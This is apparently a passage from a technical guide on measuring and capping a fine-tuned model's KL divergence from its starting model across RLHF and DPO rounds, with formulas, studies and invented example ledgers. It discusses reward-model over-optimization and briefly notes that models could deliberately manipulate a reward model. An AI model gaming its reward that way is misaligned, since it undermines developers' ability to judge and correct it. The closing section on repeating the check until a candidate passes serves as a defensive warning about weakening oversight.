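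Sampling settings can create a much larger mismatch. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p, and rescales the rest of the calculation to those tokens. In the three-response example, a setting of 0.9 would remove the refusal from π2's output and raise the chance of flattery to two-thirds. Three different figures are then available:

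| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Divergence of the full model, KL(π2‖π0) | 0.405 |
| Average k1 on the truncated samples | 0.450 |
| Divergence of the truncated system from π0 | 0.555 |

The last two differ by 0.105 nats, which is the mismatch term. Truncation can also remove every example of a rare behaviour from the sample. Developers should sample from the full distribution to measure the model itself, and separately examine the settings users will get. If they truncate π0 as well, the divergence can become infinite, because πk may produce tokens that have zero probability under the truncated π0.

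A limit on response length lowers the estimate too. If generation stops at 500 tokens, the estimate covers only the divergence over those tokens, which can't be greater than the divergence over complete responses.

Rounding is another avoidable source of error. The bfloat16 format, common in training, stores numbers between 256 and 512 only in steps of 2. A response's total log-probability could easily be −300, so storing it in this format can introduce an error of up to one nat. Developers should calculate the log-ratio for each token first and add the results in 32-bit precision.

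The effect of compressing a model's weights is harder to predict. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, preference margins on held-out pairs were 2.5 times larger in 4-bit than in 16-bit overall, but 3.4 times larger for pairs that differed in writing style and only 1.2 times larger for pairs that differed in the choice of software tool. The style pairs had the larger final margin in 4-bit, while the tool pairs did in 16-bit. No single correction factor could convert one set of margins into the other for this 4-billion-parameter model, and the same may be true of KL.

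### Estimating a value and estimating its gradient

The KL in a training log may come from a formula chosen for optimization, and a formula that is good for either optimizing or measuring the divergence can be useless for the other. Liu and colleagues show this by working out how each estimator changes the model when used as a penalty.

During training, the software samples a response, treats it as fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Each penalty multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by a coefficient. A positive coefficient lowers the response's probability, and a negative one raises it.

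| Log-ratio of the response | Correct coefficient for KL(πk‖π0) | k1 as loss | k2 as loss | k3 as loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| −5 | −5 | 1 | −5 | −147 |

k1 gives an unbiased value but fails completely as a loss. It pushes down every sampled response equally, and these pushes cancel on average. k2 gives a biased value but exactly the right gradient, provided that the samples come from the current model. Putting k1 into the reward, as PPO usually does, also gives the right gradient, because the software then uses the log-ratio as a coefficient without differentiating it.

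GRPO typically uses k3 as a loss. When πk is near π0, the gradient of this loss is a good approximation to the gradient of KL(πk‖π0). Farther away, the penalty is weak on responses that have become much more likely, because the coefficient on the gradient of their log-probability can never exceed 1, and it can be extremely strong on responses that have become much less likely. In expectation, the loss gives the gradient of KL(π0‖πk) instead of KL(πk‖π0). Liu and colleagues also note that common implementations reuse samples from a slightly older model without the necessary correction.

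Amini and colleagues found a related problem in open-source PPO software. Its KL estimate compares the older model that generated the samples with the reference, so it omits the current model's divergence from that older one. The omission is deliberate in that PPO limits this smaller step separately, but the estimate doesn't measure the current model's total KL from the reference.

Reducing noise also helps when estimating gradients. Amini and colleagues derived a version of their method for the gradient and compared it with the usual estimate, using five training runs for each. Reward and KL varied much less between runs with the new version. They then trained 18 models with each method at different penalty strengths. Of the models with the best combinations of high reward and low KL, 76% were trained with the new version. This is evidence for a better training penalty, but developers still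 need to measure the divergence of πk from π0 separately after training stops.

### A measurement recipe

The following procedure uses exact next-token divergences for the main estimate and k1 as a check.

1. Before the first round, fix the prompts, the unit, the precision of the weights, the length limit and the number of samples. A pilot run gives the standard deviation. If it is 10 nats, 400 independent prompts give a standard error of 0.5 nats, and 10,000 give 0.1.
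2. Test the software by scoring π0 against itself, which must give zero. Then generate responses from πk and compare the inference engine's log-probabilities for the chosen tokens with those from the scoring software. The average difference, added over each response, estimates the mismatch KL(μ‖πk).
3. Sample from πk at temperature 1 with no truncation, and give as many different prompts as possible one response each. Count the token that ends the response as part of it, and leave out padding.
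4. Score every response under πk and π0 with the same software and precision. At each position, record the exact next-token KL and the log-ratio of the chosen token. Add both over the response in 32-bit precision.
5. Average the two sets of sums and calculate their standard errors across prompts. The averages should agree. Calculate the difference for each prompt, and look for a software error or a sampling mismatch if the average difference is more than about three of its own standard errors from zero. In the top-p example, the exact calculation still gives 0.405 nats while k1 gives 0.450.
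6. List the responses with the largest log-ratios and read them. If the top 1% supply much of the total, the sample has probably missed others like them, and the standard error is too small.
7. State what the sample could have missed. With 2,000 independent responses and no example of some behaviour, its true frequency could still be about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

A useful record would read: "KL(π3‖π0) = 12.4 nats per response, standard error 0.3, from 2,000 held-out prompts with one response each; full sampling at temperature 1, 16-bit weights; largest log-ratio 61." The numbers are invented. These details would let another team repeat the measurement or see why theirs differs.

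## Setting the size of the budget

Developers have to find the limit on divergence by experiment. A measurement of 12.4 nats doesn't show whether a model has moved too far, and at tens of nats per response, the bound from Pinsker's inequality is too loose to help. Developers therefore train a model until its quality starts to fall, note the divergence at that point, and set the budget somewhere below it.

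### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied both the preference labels and the gold reward, and the proxy reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized against the proxies with either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

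The gold reward typically rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With best-of-10, the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, it chose a response about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34. Single prompts are much noisier than the averages, which followed two simple formulas:

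- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

Here d is the square root of KL(π‖π0), R is the gain in gold reward over π0, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues call these constants α and β, but their β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.

The best-of-n formula in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" was chosen using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then made accurate predictions up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The paper's formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to π0, because its slope is infinite there.

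The constants a and b also have a rough interpretation. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both terms normally distributed and equal in variance, each unit of proxy reward brings only half a unit of gold reward, but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues associate this kind of loss with a. They attribute the fall in gold reward, and most of b, to the reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data. A budget can limit the damage from those errors, but it can't recover the gain lost to noise.

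### Where the curves peak

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, which gives:

- d = a/(2b)
- KL at the peak = a²/(4b²)
- gain at the peak = a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. This gives:

- d = exp(a/b − 1)
- KL at the peak = exp(2a/b − 2)
- gain at the peak = b · exp(a/b − 1)

Gao and colleagues plot their fitted constants without listing the values, so the table uses illustrative ones. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold reward.

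| Method | a | b | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.125 | 81 | 1.13 | 602 |

With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at about n = 147. In experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimize, so developers can't take a limit from one method and apply it to the other. In this example, reinforcement learning would lose nearly half of its possible gain under a limit of 4 nats, while a limit of 81 nats would not stop best-of-n at any feasible n.

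For reinforcement learning, the position of the peak is very sensitive to the constants because a/b is in an exponent. If the true b is 0.125 and a developer underestimates it by 10%, the predicted peak is 166 nats instead of 81. If the developer overestimates it by 10%, the predicted peak is 46 nats.

The curve is flat near its peak. The table shows how much of the maximum gain remains at other distances. These percentages follow from the formulas and are the same for all positive a and b.

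| KL, relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Setting the limit at half the estimated peak is therefore a precaution that sacrifices little of the possible gain. In the reinforcement learning example, the developer who predicted a peak of 166 nats would set a limit of 83, almost exactly the true peak. The one who predicted 46 would set a limit of 23 and still get 87% of the possible gain.

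The budget also depends on the quality of the reward model. Gao and colleagues could fit their reinforcement learning results with the same a for every size of reward model, while b fell as the reward model grew. If a larger reward model lowered b from 0.125 to 0.1 in the example, the peak would move from 81 to 403 nats. More preference data also improved gold scores and reduced over-optimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

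### Why the proxy reward can't set the limit

The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, so its trend can't be used to predict the peak. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this relationship in models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used a KL penalty so weak that it probably had little effect during most of training.

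A proposed explanation for why reward grows with the square root of KL is that training changes the model only slightly. For a small change, KL grows with the square of the change's size, because KL is at its minimum of zero when the trained and initial models are identical. Reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because nobody had optimized the initial model for that reward.

This relationship helps developers predict how much divergence a given proxy gain will require. For example, doubling the gain takes about four times the KL. But developers can't use it to tell whether the gain is real. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxy rewards grew roughly linearly with the square root of KL at large distances, even where gold rewards were falling.

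Bai and colleagues used a second reward model as a check. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained against one model and scored the results with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second fell below the first. The gap opened more slowly with larger reward models. This check needs no new labels, but both reward models may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence of quality.

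They also had crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in training. The models improved significantly, but the workers' preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions. This method of finding a limit is more reliable but more expensive.

### Direct alignment methods

DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each method and size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

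With weak penalties, models often reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. IPO generally kept KL lower than the other methods and over-optimized less. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward correlated much with the win rate, so developers can't use them to find the peak.

In a small example from the paper, there are three possible responses, and the data contains only two comparisons, one preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The DPO loss then depends only on the relative probability of A and B. It is just as low for a model that splits its responses evenly between A and B as for one that almost always gives C, which nobody has judged. If the starting model gives each response a third of the time, the first model is 0.41 nats away from it and the second is 1.10 nats away. A limit of 0.5 nats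 would therefore rule out only the model that almost always gives C.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape they had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The two formulas can predict quite different results outside the measured range, so developers using DPO should rely on measurements around the peak instead of extending a fitted curve. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated each model on 256 prompts, so a win rate of 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and small differences near a peak could easily be chance.

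Later work has cast doubt on KL as a universal measure of over-optimization. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the anchor raised gold reward at the same total KL in some experiments. Other studies have found that the tolerable distance varies between rounds and models.

### How fresh preferences move the limit

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to repeated rounds. They assumed that a and b stay the same, that each round trains against a new reward model, and that the square roots of the round divergences add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gain is

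R(d) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

The peak is then at k times the original d, and therefore k² times the original KL. In the example above, four rounds would move the peak from 81 to about 1,300 nats and quadruple the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and called for tests of its assumptions.

Wolf and colleagues later ran such a multi-round experiment, though it did not directly test the formula. In each of four rounds, they collected simulated preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained their Pythia model for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 units. They measured gold reward on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

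In the first round, gold reward collapsed and became negative once KL exceeded about 200 nats. In the fourth round, models restarted from π0 kept a positive gold reward even at high KL. Fitting the reward model to all the preferences collected so far worked best, and its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

More labels explain only part of the improvement. Two other strategies kept the amount of training data constant, one by using only the latest preferences and the other by sampling from every round. Both also prevented the collapse, though they did less well than using all the data. Bai and colleagues found something similar with human labels. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from early models and another on the same number from a mixture of early and later models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

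Wolf and colleagues also compared three ways to begin each new round.

| Starting point of the round | Total KL at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | Zero | Most robust, but with less scope for continued improvement |
| Weights partway between the last round's starting and final weights | High | Steady average improvement, but badly over-optimized runs didn't recover |
| The last round's final model | High | No recovery from early over-optimization |

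Wolf and colleagues attribute the last method's failure partly to the model's responses becoming less varied after prolonged training, which left the new reward model with few different responses to reinforce. Larger reward models improved the method that started partway, and the researchers suggest it might eventually match restarting from π0.

These results neither support nor refute multiplying the limit by k². The runs that continued from the last model most closely match the formula's setting, and they did worst, but each round trained for a fixed number of steps, possibly well past its peak. In the restarted runs, where every round began again at zero KL, gains became small after about three rounds.

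The results show that a limit set in the first round can become too tight. Suppose a team sees the collapse at 200 nats and sets a budget of 100. By the fourth round, its reward model has been trained on responses from earlier models that had moved farther from π0, and it may be accurate well beyond 100 nats. Keeping the old limit would then prevent useful improvement.

A limit can also become too loose. If the team raises it to 300 nats after a successful third round, then trains a fourth round on old labels, the reward model may score the current model's responses inaccurately. Poor new labels can cause the same problem. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of preferences correctly on responses from their earliest models, but only 67% on responses from their latest. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so later labels may provide less guidance even when they are recent.

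Retraining also didn't remove over-optimization entirely. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards as well as their averages. In every round, the mismatch between the distributions grew again at high KL, even in later rounds where the average rewards were close.

### Model size

Experiments on small models take less compute, but there is too little evidence to justify applying their KL limits to larger models. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. However, they tested only these two sizes and warned that testing more might reveal a different pattern.

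Rafailov and colleagues found a clear difference between model sizes with DPO and related methods. At the same penalty strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much farther from π0 than the larger models and started to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

The 2025 results in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* are harder to fit into a trend. The experiments used reinforcement learning on the same task and model sizes, but replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for less predictable output. At a suitably low learning rate, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from π0 without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at similar KL values. A KL limit based on either of the other models could have failed to prevent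 this over-optimization.

The paper concludes that workable KL budgets depend on the model. Each configuration had only one run, so the odd result for the middle size may be partly chance. The unusual training objective is another reason for caution. Even so, there is no established formula for converting a KL budget from one model size to another.

The source of the preference data may explain some of the differences. Bai and colleagues collected nearly all of their data from 52-billion-parameter models, then used it to train much smaller ones as well. The smaller models were less stable, and the researchers thought this was probably because their responses looked unlike the reward model's training data. A small model's responses can therefore be unlike that data even before its KL from π0 has risen.

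### A calibration procedure

The following procedure finds a limit for one model and one training pipeline.

1. **Run a pilot.** Use the same starting model, reward model, training method and prompts as in the main run. Weaken the penalty if necessary so that the model moves beyond the expected peak. Repeat the run with at least three random seeds.
2. **Save checkpoints at several distances.** Space them roughly evenly by the square root of KL, since rewards tend to change more smoothly on that scale. For example, use 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 nats. Measure KL in the same way as for the budget.
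3. **Judge each checkpoint.** Ask people to compare its responses with π0's on held-out prompts, without telling them which model wrote which. A stronger reward model can judge many more checkpoints, but people should check the ones around its apparent peak.
4. **Find the earliest clear fall.** Take the lowest KL at which any run has become clearly worse than at one of its earlier checkpoints.
5. **Apply a margin.** Half of that KL is a reasonable default. Use less if a mistake would be costly or the runs disagree widely.

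Here is an example with invented results. The figures are win rates against π0, in percent.

| KL from π0 | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 57 | 55 | 56.0 |
| 25 | 60 | 61 | 58 | 59.7 |
| 50 | 63 | 62 | 61 | 62.0 |
| 100 | 64 | 57 | 62 | 61.0 |
| 200 | 59 | 50 | 58 | 55.7 |

Quality in Run B fell five points between 50 and 100 nats, so the earliest clear fall is at 100 nats and the limit becomes 50. Average quality across the runs is almost unchanged over that interval, and a team that had done only Run A might have concluded that 100 nats was safe.

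Repeated runs matter because training is noisy. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, final reward didn't rise or fall smoothly with KL across penalty strengths, which the paper treats as a sign of significant noise. Within a single run, KL can also rise too far and then fall as training converges, as *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes for a standard run. The paper warns that a rule for stopping at a target KL could end such a run too early. A pilot should therefore continue after first reaching each target distance and keep its checkpoints in order.

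The number of comparisons determines what counts as a clear fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in win rate against π0 from 60% to 55% at the 5% significance level, a team needs about 1,500 comparisons for each checkpoint, or 3,000 in total. Comparing the two checkpoints directly takes far fewer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better one should win about 55% of the time, and about 750 comparisons are enough to distinguish that from an even chance. A team can use win rates against π0 to find the general shape of the curve, then compare neighbouring checkpoints directly around the peak.

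If quality never falls during the pilot, the highest KL tested seems acceptable, but the team cannot justify a higher limit. If quality falls from the first checkpoint, the reward model needs work before any limit will be useful.

Compute may be a smaller obstacle than labelling. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 to run all four rounds with one seed, and another 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. A large model costs far more to train, but the pilot only needs to cover one round, and its checkpoints can generate responses for the next set of preferences.

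### When to recalibrate

A KL limit calibrated on one pipeline may not transfer to another, even if both measure KL in nats. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter behaviour within a small KL budget. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models they studied could not do.

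Teams should repeat the calibration after any of these changes:

- a different starting model, including one of another size
- a new type or size of reward model, or a different group of judges
- a different training method, learning rate or schedule for refreshing the anchor
- a substantial change in the prompts or the permitted length of responses

If only the preferences are new and the rest of the pipeline is unchanged, a smaller check is enough. After fitting the new reward model, the team can train a short pilot from the model that will begin the round and have people judge checkpoints just below, at and just above the current limit. If quality starts to fall before the limit, the team should lower the limit before the full round begins. If quality is still rising past the limit, the team has some evidence for raising it, but only as far as the new checkpoints reach. Without fresh preferences,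 the team has no such evidence and should leave the limit alone or lower it.

If a team raises the limit too readily, for example by adding 50 nats after every successful round, the budget limits each round but no longer limits the total. The judges may also share a bias with the reward model, so that both score the model higher as it becomes more flattering. Before the first round, the team should therefore write down how much evidence an increase requires and set a maximum that no preference score can override. To exceed that maximum, the team should have to test the new model as thoroughly as it tested π0.

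## Checking a round and acting when it exceeds the budget

Once a team has set a limit B, it needs a rule for deciding whether each new model is within the limit and what to do with a model that exceeds it. The team should write down both the limit and the rule before the first round.

### The acceptance rule

The rule has four outcomes: accept the candidate, correct it and measure again, reject it and keep the previous model, or stop training altogether.

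```
before round 1:
    store π0; fix B, the margin z and the maximum number of checks
    set aside an unused batch of prompts for every check
    current ← π0

for each round:
    candidate ← train(current, new preferences)
    loop:
        D, s ← estimated KL(candidate ‖ π0) and its standard error,
               from an unused batch of prompts
        write D, s and the decision in the ledger
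        if D + z·s ≤ B:
            if candidate passes the quality and safety tests:
                current ← candidate                  (accept)
            else: discard candidate                  (reject)
            leave the loop
        if no checks or useful corrections remain:
            discard candidate                        (reject)
            leave the loop
        candidate ← correct(candidate)               (correct)
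    if too little of B remains for a useful round:
        keep current and end training                (stop)
```

After a rejection, the team can try another round with different preferences, but each attempt uses up some of the planned checks.

The ledger below uses invented figures. The budget is 20 nats per response, every estimate has a standard error of 1 nat, and the margin is two standard errors, so a candidate passes if its estimate is 18 nats or lower.

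| Round | Estimated total | Estimate plus margin | Decision | Room left below 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Accept | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | Accept | 12 |
| 3 | 11 | 13 | Accept | 7 |
| 4 | 17 | 19 | Accept | 1 |
| 5 | 24 | 26 | Correct or reject | None |

Round 5 far exceeds the divergence budget. The team could have predicted this, because the total had risen by 6 nats in round 4 and only 1 nat remained. Ending training after round 4, or changing the settings before round 5, would have avoided wasting a round.

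If the estimates are approximately normal, a model whose true total is exactly 20 nats passes about 2% of the time. The margin also causes a model at 17 nats, which is within the budget, to fail about 16% of the time. Using four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and raise the highest passing estimate from 18 to 19 nats.

Two papers have used similar limits, but on single training runs rather than a series of preference rounds. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every run that ended more than 20 nats from the original model, because larger divergences had tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) stopped runs that reached a KL of 200.

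### Corrections that need no new training

The correction that takes the least work is to go back to an earlier checkpoint from the same round. The team only has to save and measure checkpoints, but it loses whatever the model learned after that checkpoint.

The accuracy lost by stopping early can vary a lot. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a KL-based stopping rule in nine runs where a 4-billion-parameter student learned from a larger teacher. With a threshold of 0.6, training stopped after an average of 49 steps, and accuracy averaged 1.09 percentage points below each run's best. The average gap was close to zero with 8- and 14-billion-parameter teachers but 3.23 points with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The KL in these runs wasn't measured from π0, and the paper warns that its results don't validate the threshold for other pairs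 of models.

A second option is to move the model's weights part of the way back to π0:

θ(η) = (1 − η) · θ0 + η · θk

Here θ0 and θk are the weights of π0 and the candidate. Setting η = 1 leaves the candidate unchanged, and η = 0 restores π0. Ramé and colleagues used this formula in the last of three steps in training Gemma 7B. They first trained two models separately, each anchored to a running average of its own weights, then merged the two and interpolated the result towards the initial model. As they lowered η, KL fell by a larger proportion than reward did.

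The earlier example with normally distributed rewards suggests why. If interpolation multiplies every log-ratio by η, it multiplies the reward gain by η and KL by η². For round 5 in the ledger, KL would be 19.4 nats at η = 0.9 and 17.3 at η = 0.85. A real network won't follow the formula exactly, so the team should measure several values of η.

At the same KL, Ramé and colleagues' interpolated models had higher rewards than checkpoints from the original runs. This favours interpolation over an earlier checkpoint, although merging two runs may explain some of the advantage. The researchers measured reward with the same reward model that guided training and had no stronger one to check the results. In separate side-by-side comparisons against the Mixtral model, their models' preference score rose from 0.13 after one iteration to 0.18 after three, then levelled off.

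Their method also differs from a total budget because, in later iterations, they usually interpolated towards the weights that began that iteration. Doing the same in round 5 would pull the model towards π4, which is already 17 nats from π0. To reduce the total reliably, the team should interpolate towards π0's weights.

Averaging models from several rounds is a related option. Fu and Xue keep the models from all rounds so far and use the preference data to learn each model's weight in the average. An extra term discourages putting all the weight on one model. The averaged model then becomes the anchor for the next round of DPO.

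With 10% of the preference labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%, while a simple average reached 63.7%. With 30% flipped, it raised the win rate from 53.2% to 58.9%. At 50%, the two methods were almost equal. Fu and Xue don't report divergence from π0, and their final model is the one trained in the last round, not the average. Their results therefore support averaging as a way to choose a better anchor. A team could also submit an averaged model as a corrected candidate, but would have to measure its divergence and quality separately.

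### Training again

If no existing model passes, the team can rerun the round with a larger β. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives a useful bound on what the penalty achieves. The optimal model must score at least as well on the training objective as its anchor, whose KL penalty is zero, so

KL(π* ‖ π_anchor) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

If the average reward can rise by at most 3 units, the anchor is π0, and β = 1/6, then the exact optimum's divergence from π0 is at most 18 nats. When the reward is normally distributed under the anchor, the true divergence is half as large as the bound. If the anchor is π4, the bound limits only the divergence from π4.

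A rerun takes as much compute as the original round and may still exceed the limit, so the team can first preview the effect of a larger β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the optimal model for a different β by combining the trained model's next-token scores with the anchor's. The estimate assumes that the same combination works token by token, so the team still needs to check the rerun.

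The most thorough option is to restart from π0, the most robust starting point in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, with all the preference data collected so far. This resets the total divergence to zero and removes incidental changes in wording and format that added divergence without improving quality. The team keeps its preference data but has to do a full training run and loses the progress stored in the later models. Comparisons involving responses that π0 would rarely write can still help a reward model judge such responses, but DPO would train directly on text far from what π0 produces.

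### Controlling the total during training

A team can also try to prevent an excessive total by adjusting β while the model trains. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. Their controller compares the model's KL with a target and changes β in two steps:

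e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The clip function limits the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2, so β can change by at most 2% per update. If the KL is 24 nats and the target is 16, the relative error is 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes about 35 such updates. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or 0.33 nats per token.

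They measured KL from the original model, as a total budget requires. If the controller used KL from a refreshed anchor, it would lower β after each refresh and let the model move away faster. The penalty should also be measured from π0, because a stronger pull towards π4 can't reliably bring the total KL below the 17 nats π4 has already reached.

The KL can fluctuate around the controller's target, so with a limit of 18 nats, the team might aim for 16 and still check the finished model. The controller also lowers β whenever the KL is below the target, as PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation explains. This tends to push the KL up toward the target even if a smaller change would be enough. A simple remedy is to let the controller raise β but never lower it below its initial value.

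Raising β during training can also harm the result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward began to fall partway through a PPO run with an adaptive controller. According to the paper, this happened because the model had moved so far from the starting model that the KL term dominated the reward.

Adaptive control is now uncommon. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the TRL library had an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4 but later removed it, and that most current recipes use a small fixed β or no KL penalty. He also describes a 2026 recipe for terminal agents in which a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so its developers left the penalty out. A team using such a recipe would have to add a penalty before a controller could adjust it.

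#### A second penalty to π0

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine a penalty to the current model, πt, with one to π0:

β · [α · KL(π ‖ π0) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ πt)]

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much π0 counts. He and colleagues prove that the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty for diverging from a mixture of the two models, whose probabilities are proportional to π0^α · πt^(1−α).

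With a fixed reward and exact optimization in every round, even a small α keeps the total divergence bounded. The total log-ratio approaches that of a single round from π0 with penalty αβ. In the normal case with β = 1 and α = 0.2, the total divergence approaches 12.5 nats. Without the π0 term, it reaches 12.5 nats after five rounds and 50 after ten.

He et al. added the two penalties to PPO and tested the models on 1,000 prompts about helpfulness, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. The two versions beat π0 in 88.4% and 90.4% of comparisons, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. The experiment isn't evidence that the second penalty keeps the total low, because its aim was to let the model find good responses farther from π0. As with any penalty, larger rewards can outweigh it. Doubling the reward in the normal case would raise the limiting total from 12.5 to 50 nats. The second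 penalty is a good alternative for a team that wants to discourage drift without rejecting rounds, and it can also make rejections less frequent under a hard limit.

#### Limiting the weights

*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hard limit on how far the model's weights can move from θ0. After each update, the algorithm measures the straight-line distance between the current weights and θ0. If the distance exceeds a radius ρ, the algorithm moves the weights back along the line to θ0 until the distance equals ρ. This is weight interpolation with η equal to ρ divided by the measured distance.

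The check is exact and needs no sampled responses, but it limits the divergence of the model's outputs only if weight changes have predictable effects. Wu and colleagues' theory covers a simple model that scores each response with an adjustable weighted sum of fixed features. If the feature vector's length never exceeds 1, a weight change of size ρ can alter any response's log-probability by at most 2ρ, so the max divergence, and therefore the KL, can't exceed 2ρ.

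Large language models have no comparably useful conversion from weight change to divergence. In some networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, although the weights have moved a long way. But if a weight multiplies an internal value of 50, changing the weight by 0.1 can raise a token's score by 5 and multiply its odds by about 148. Zhao and colleagues also found in their comparison of optimizers that larger weight changes didn't systematically cause more forgetting.

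Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their main language-model experiments, which trained small adapters, don't match the theory's assumptions. On a safety dataset, their method won 43% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, while an earlier version won 29%. They attribute the improvement to a KL penalty they had added, so the result doesn't test the weight limit. A team could use a weight limit as a safeguard that takes little compute during training, with a radius chosen from a pilot run, but it would still need to measure KL afterwards.

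### Comparing the remedies for round 5

The next table compares the remedies in an idealized version of the ledger, where every round pushes the model in the same direction, so the proxy reward gained since π0 is proportional to the square root of the total divergence. Each remedy except keeping π4 or averaging is set to reach 18 nats. The last column gives the proxy gain as a share of the rejected round 5 model's gain.

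| Remedy | Setting | New training | Proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep π4 | None | None | 84% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 15% of the way through the round's reward gain | None | 87% |
| Interpolate towards π0 | η = 0.87 | None | 87% |
| Average the models from rounds 3, 4 and 5 | Equal weights, about 17 nats | None | 84% |
| Rerun round 5 | β about 6.5 times as large | One round | 87% |
| Restart from π0 | Stop at 18 nats | A full run | 87% |

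The choice of remedy makes almost no difference here, because only 1 nat of the budget remained after round 4. A corrected model would have about 3% more proxy reward than π4, and a model at exactly 18 nats would pass the check only half the time. So the team should keep π4 unless an easy correction produces a model that people clearly prefer to it.

The remedies differ more when some of the divergence comes from changes that don't improve quality. If a new habit of formatting every answer as a list added 8 of the 24 nats, interpolation would weaken the useful changes along with the habit. Restarting with a reward that no longer favours lists might remove most of those 8 nats and keep more of the useful changes. The team can look for such habits in the responses with the largest log-ratios, which it should already have read.

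### How a team can defeat the check

The simplest way to defeat the check is to rerun it until the candidate passes. A model with a true total of 20 nats has about a 2% chance of passing one check. If the team measures it ten times with new samples and accepts any pass, the chance rises to 21%, and with 30 measurements it is about 50%.

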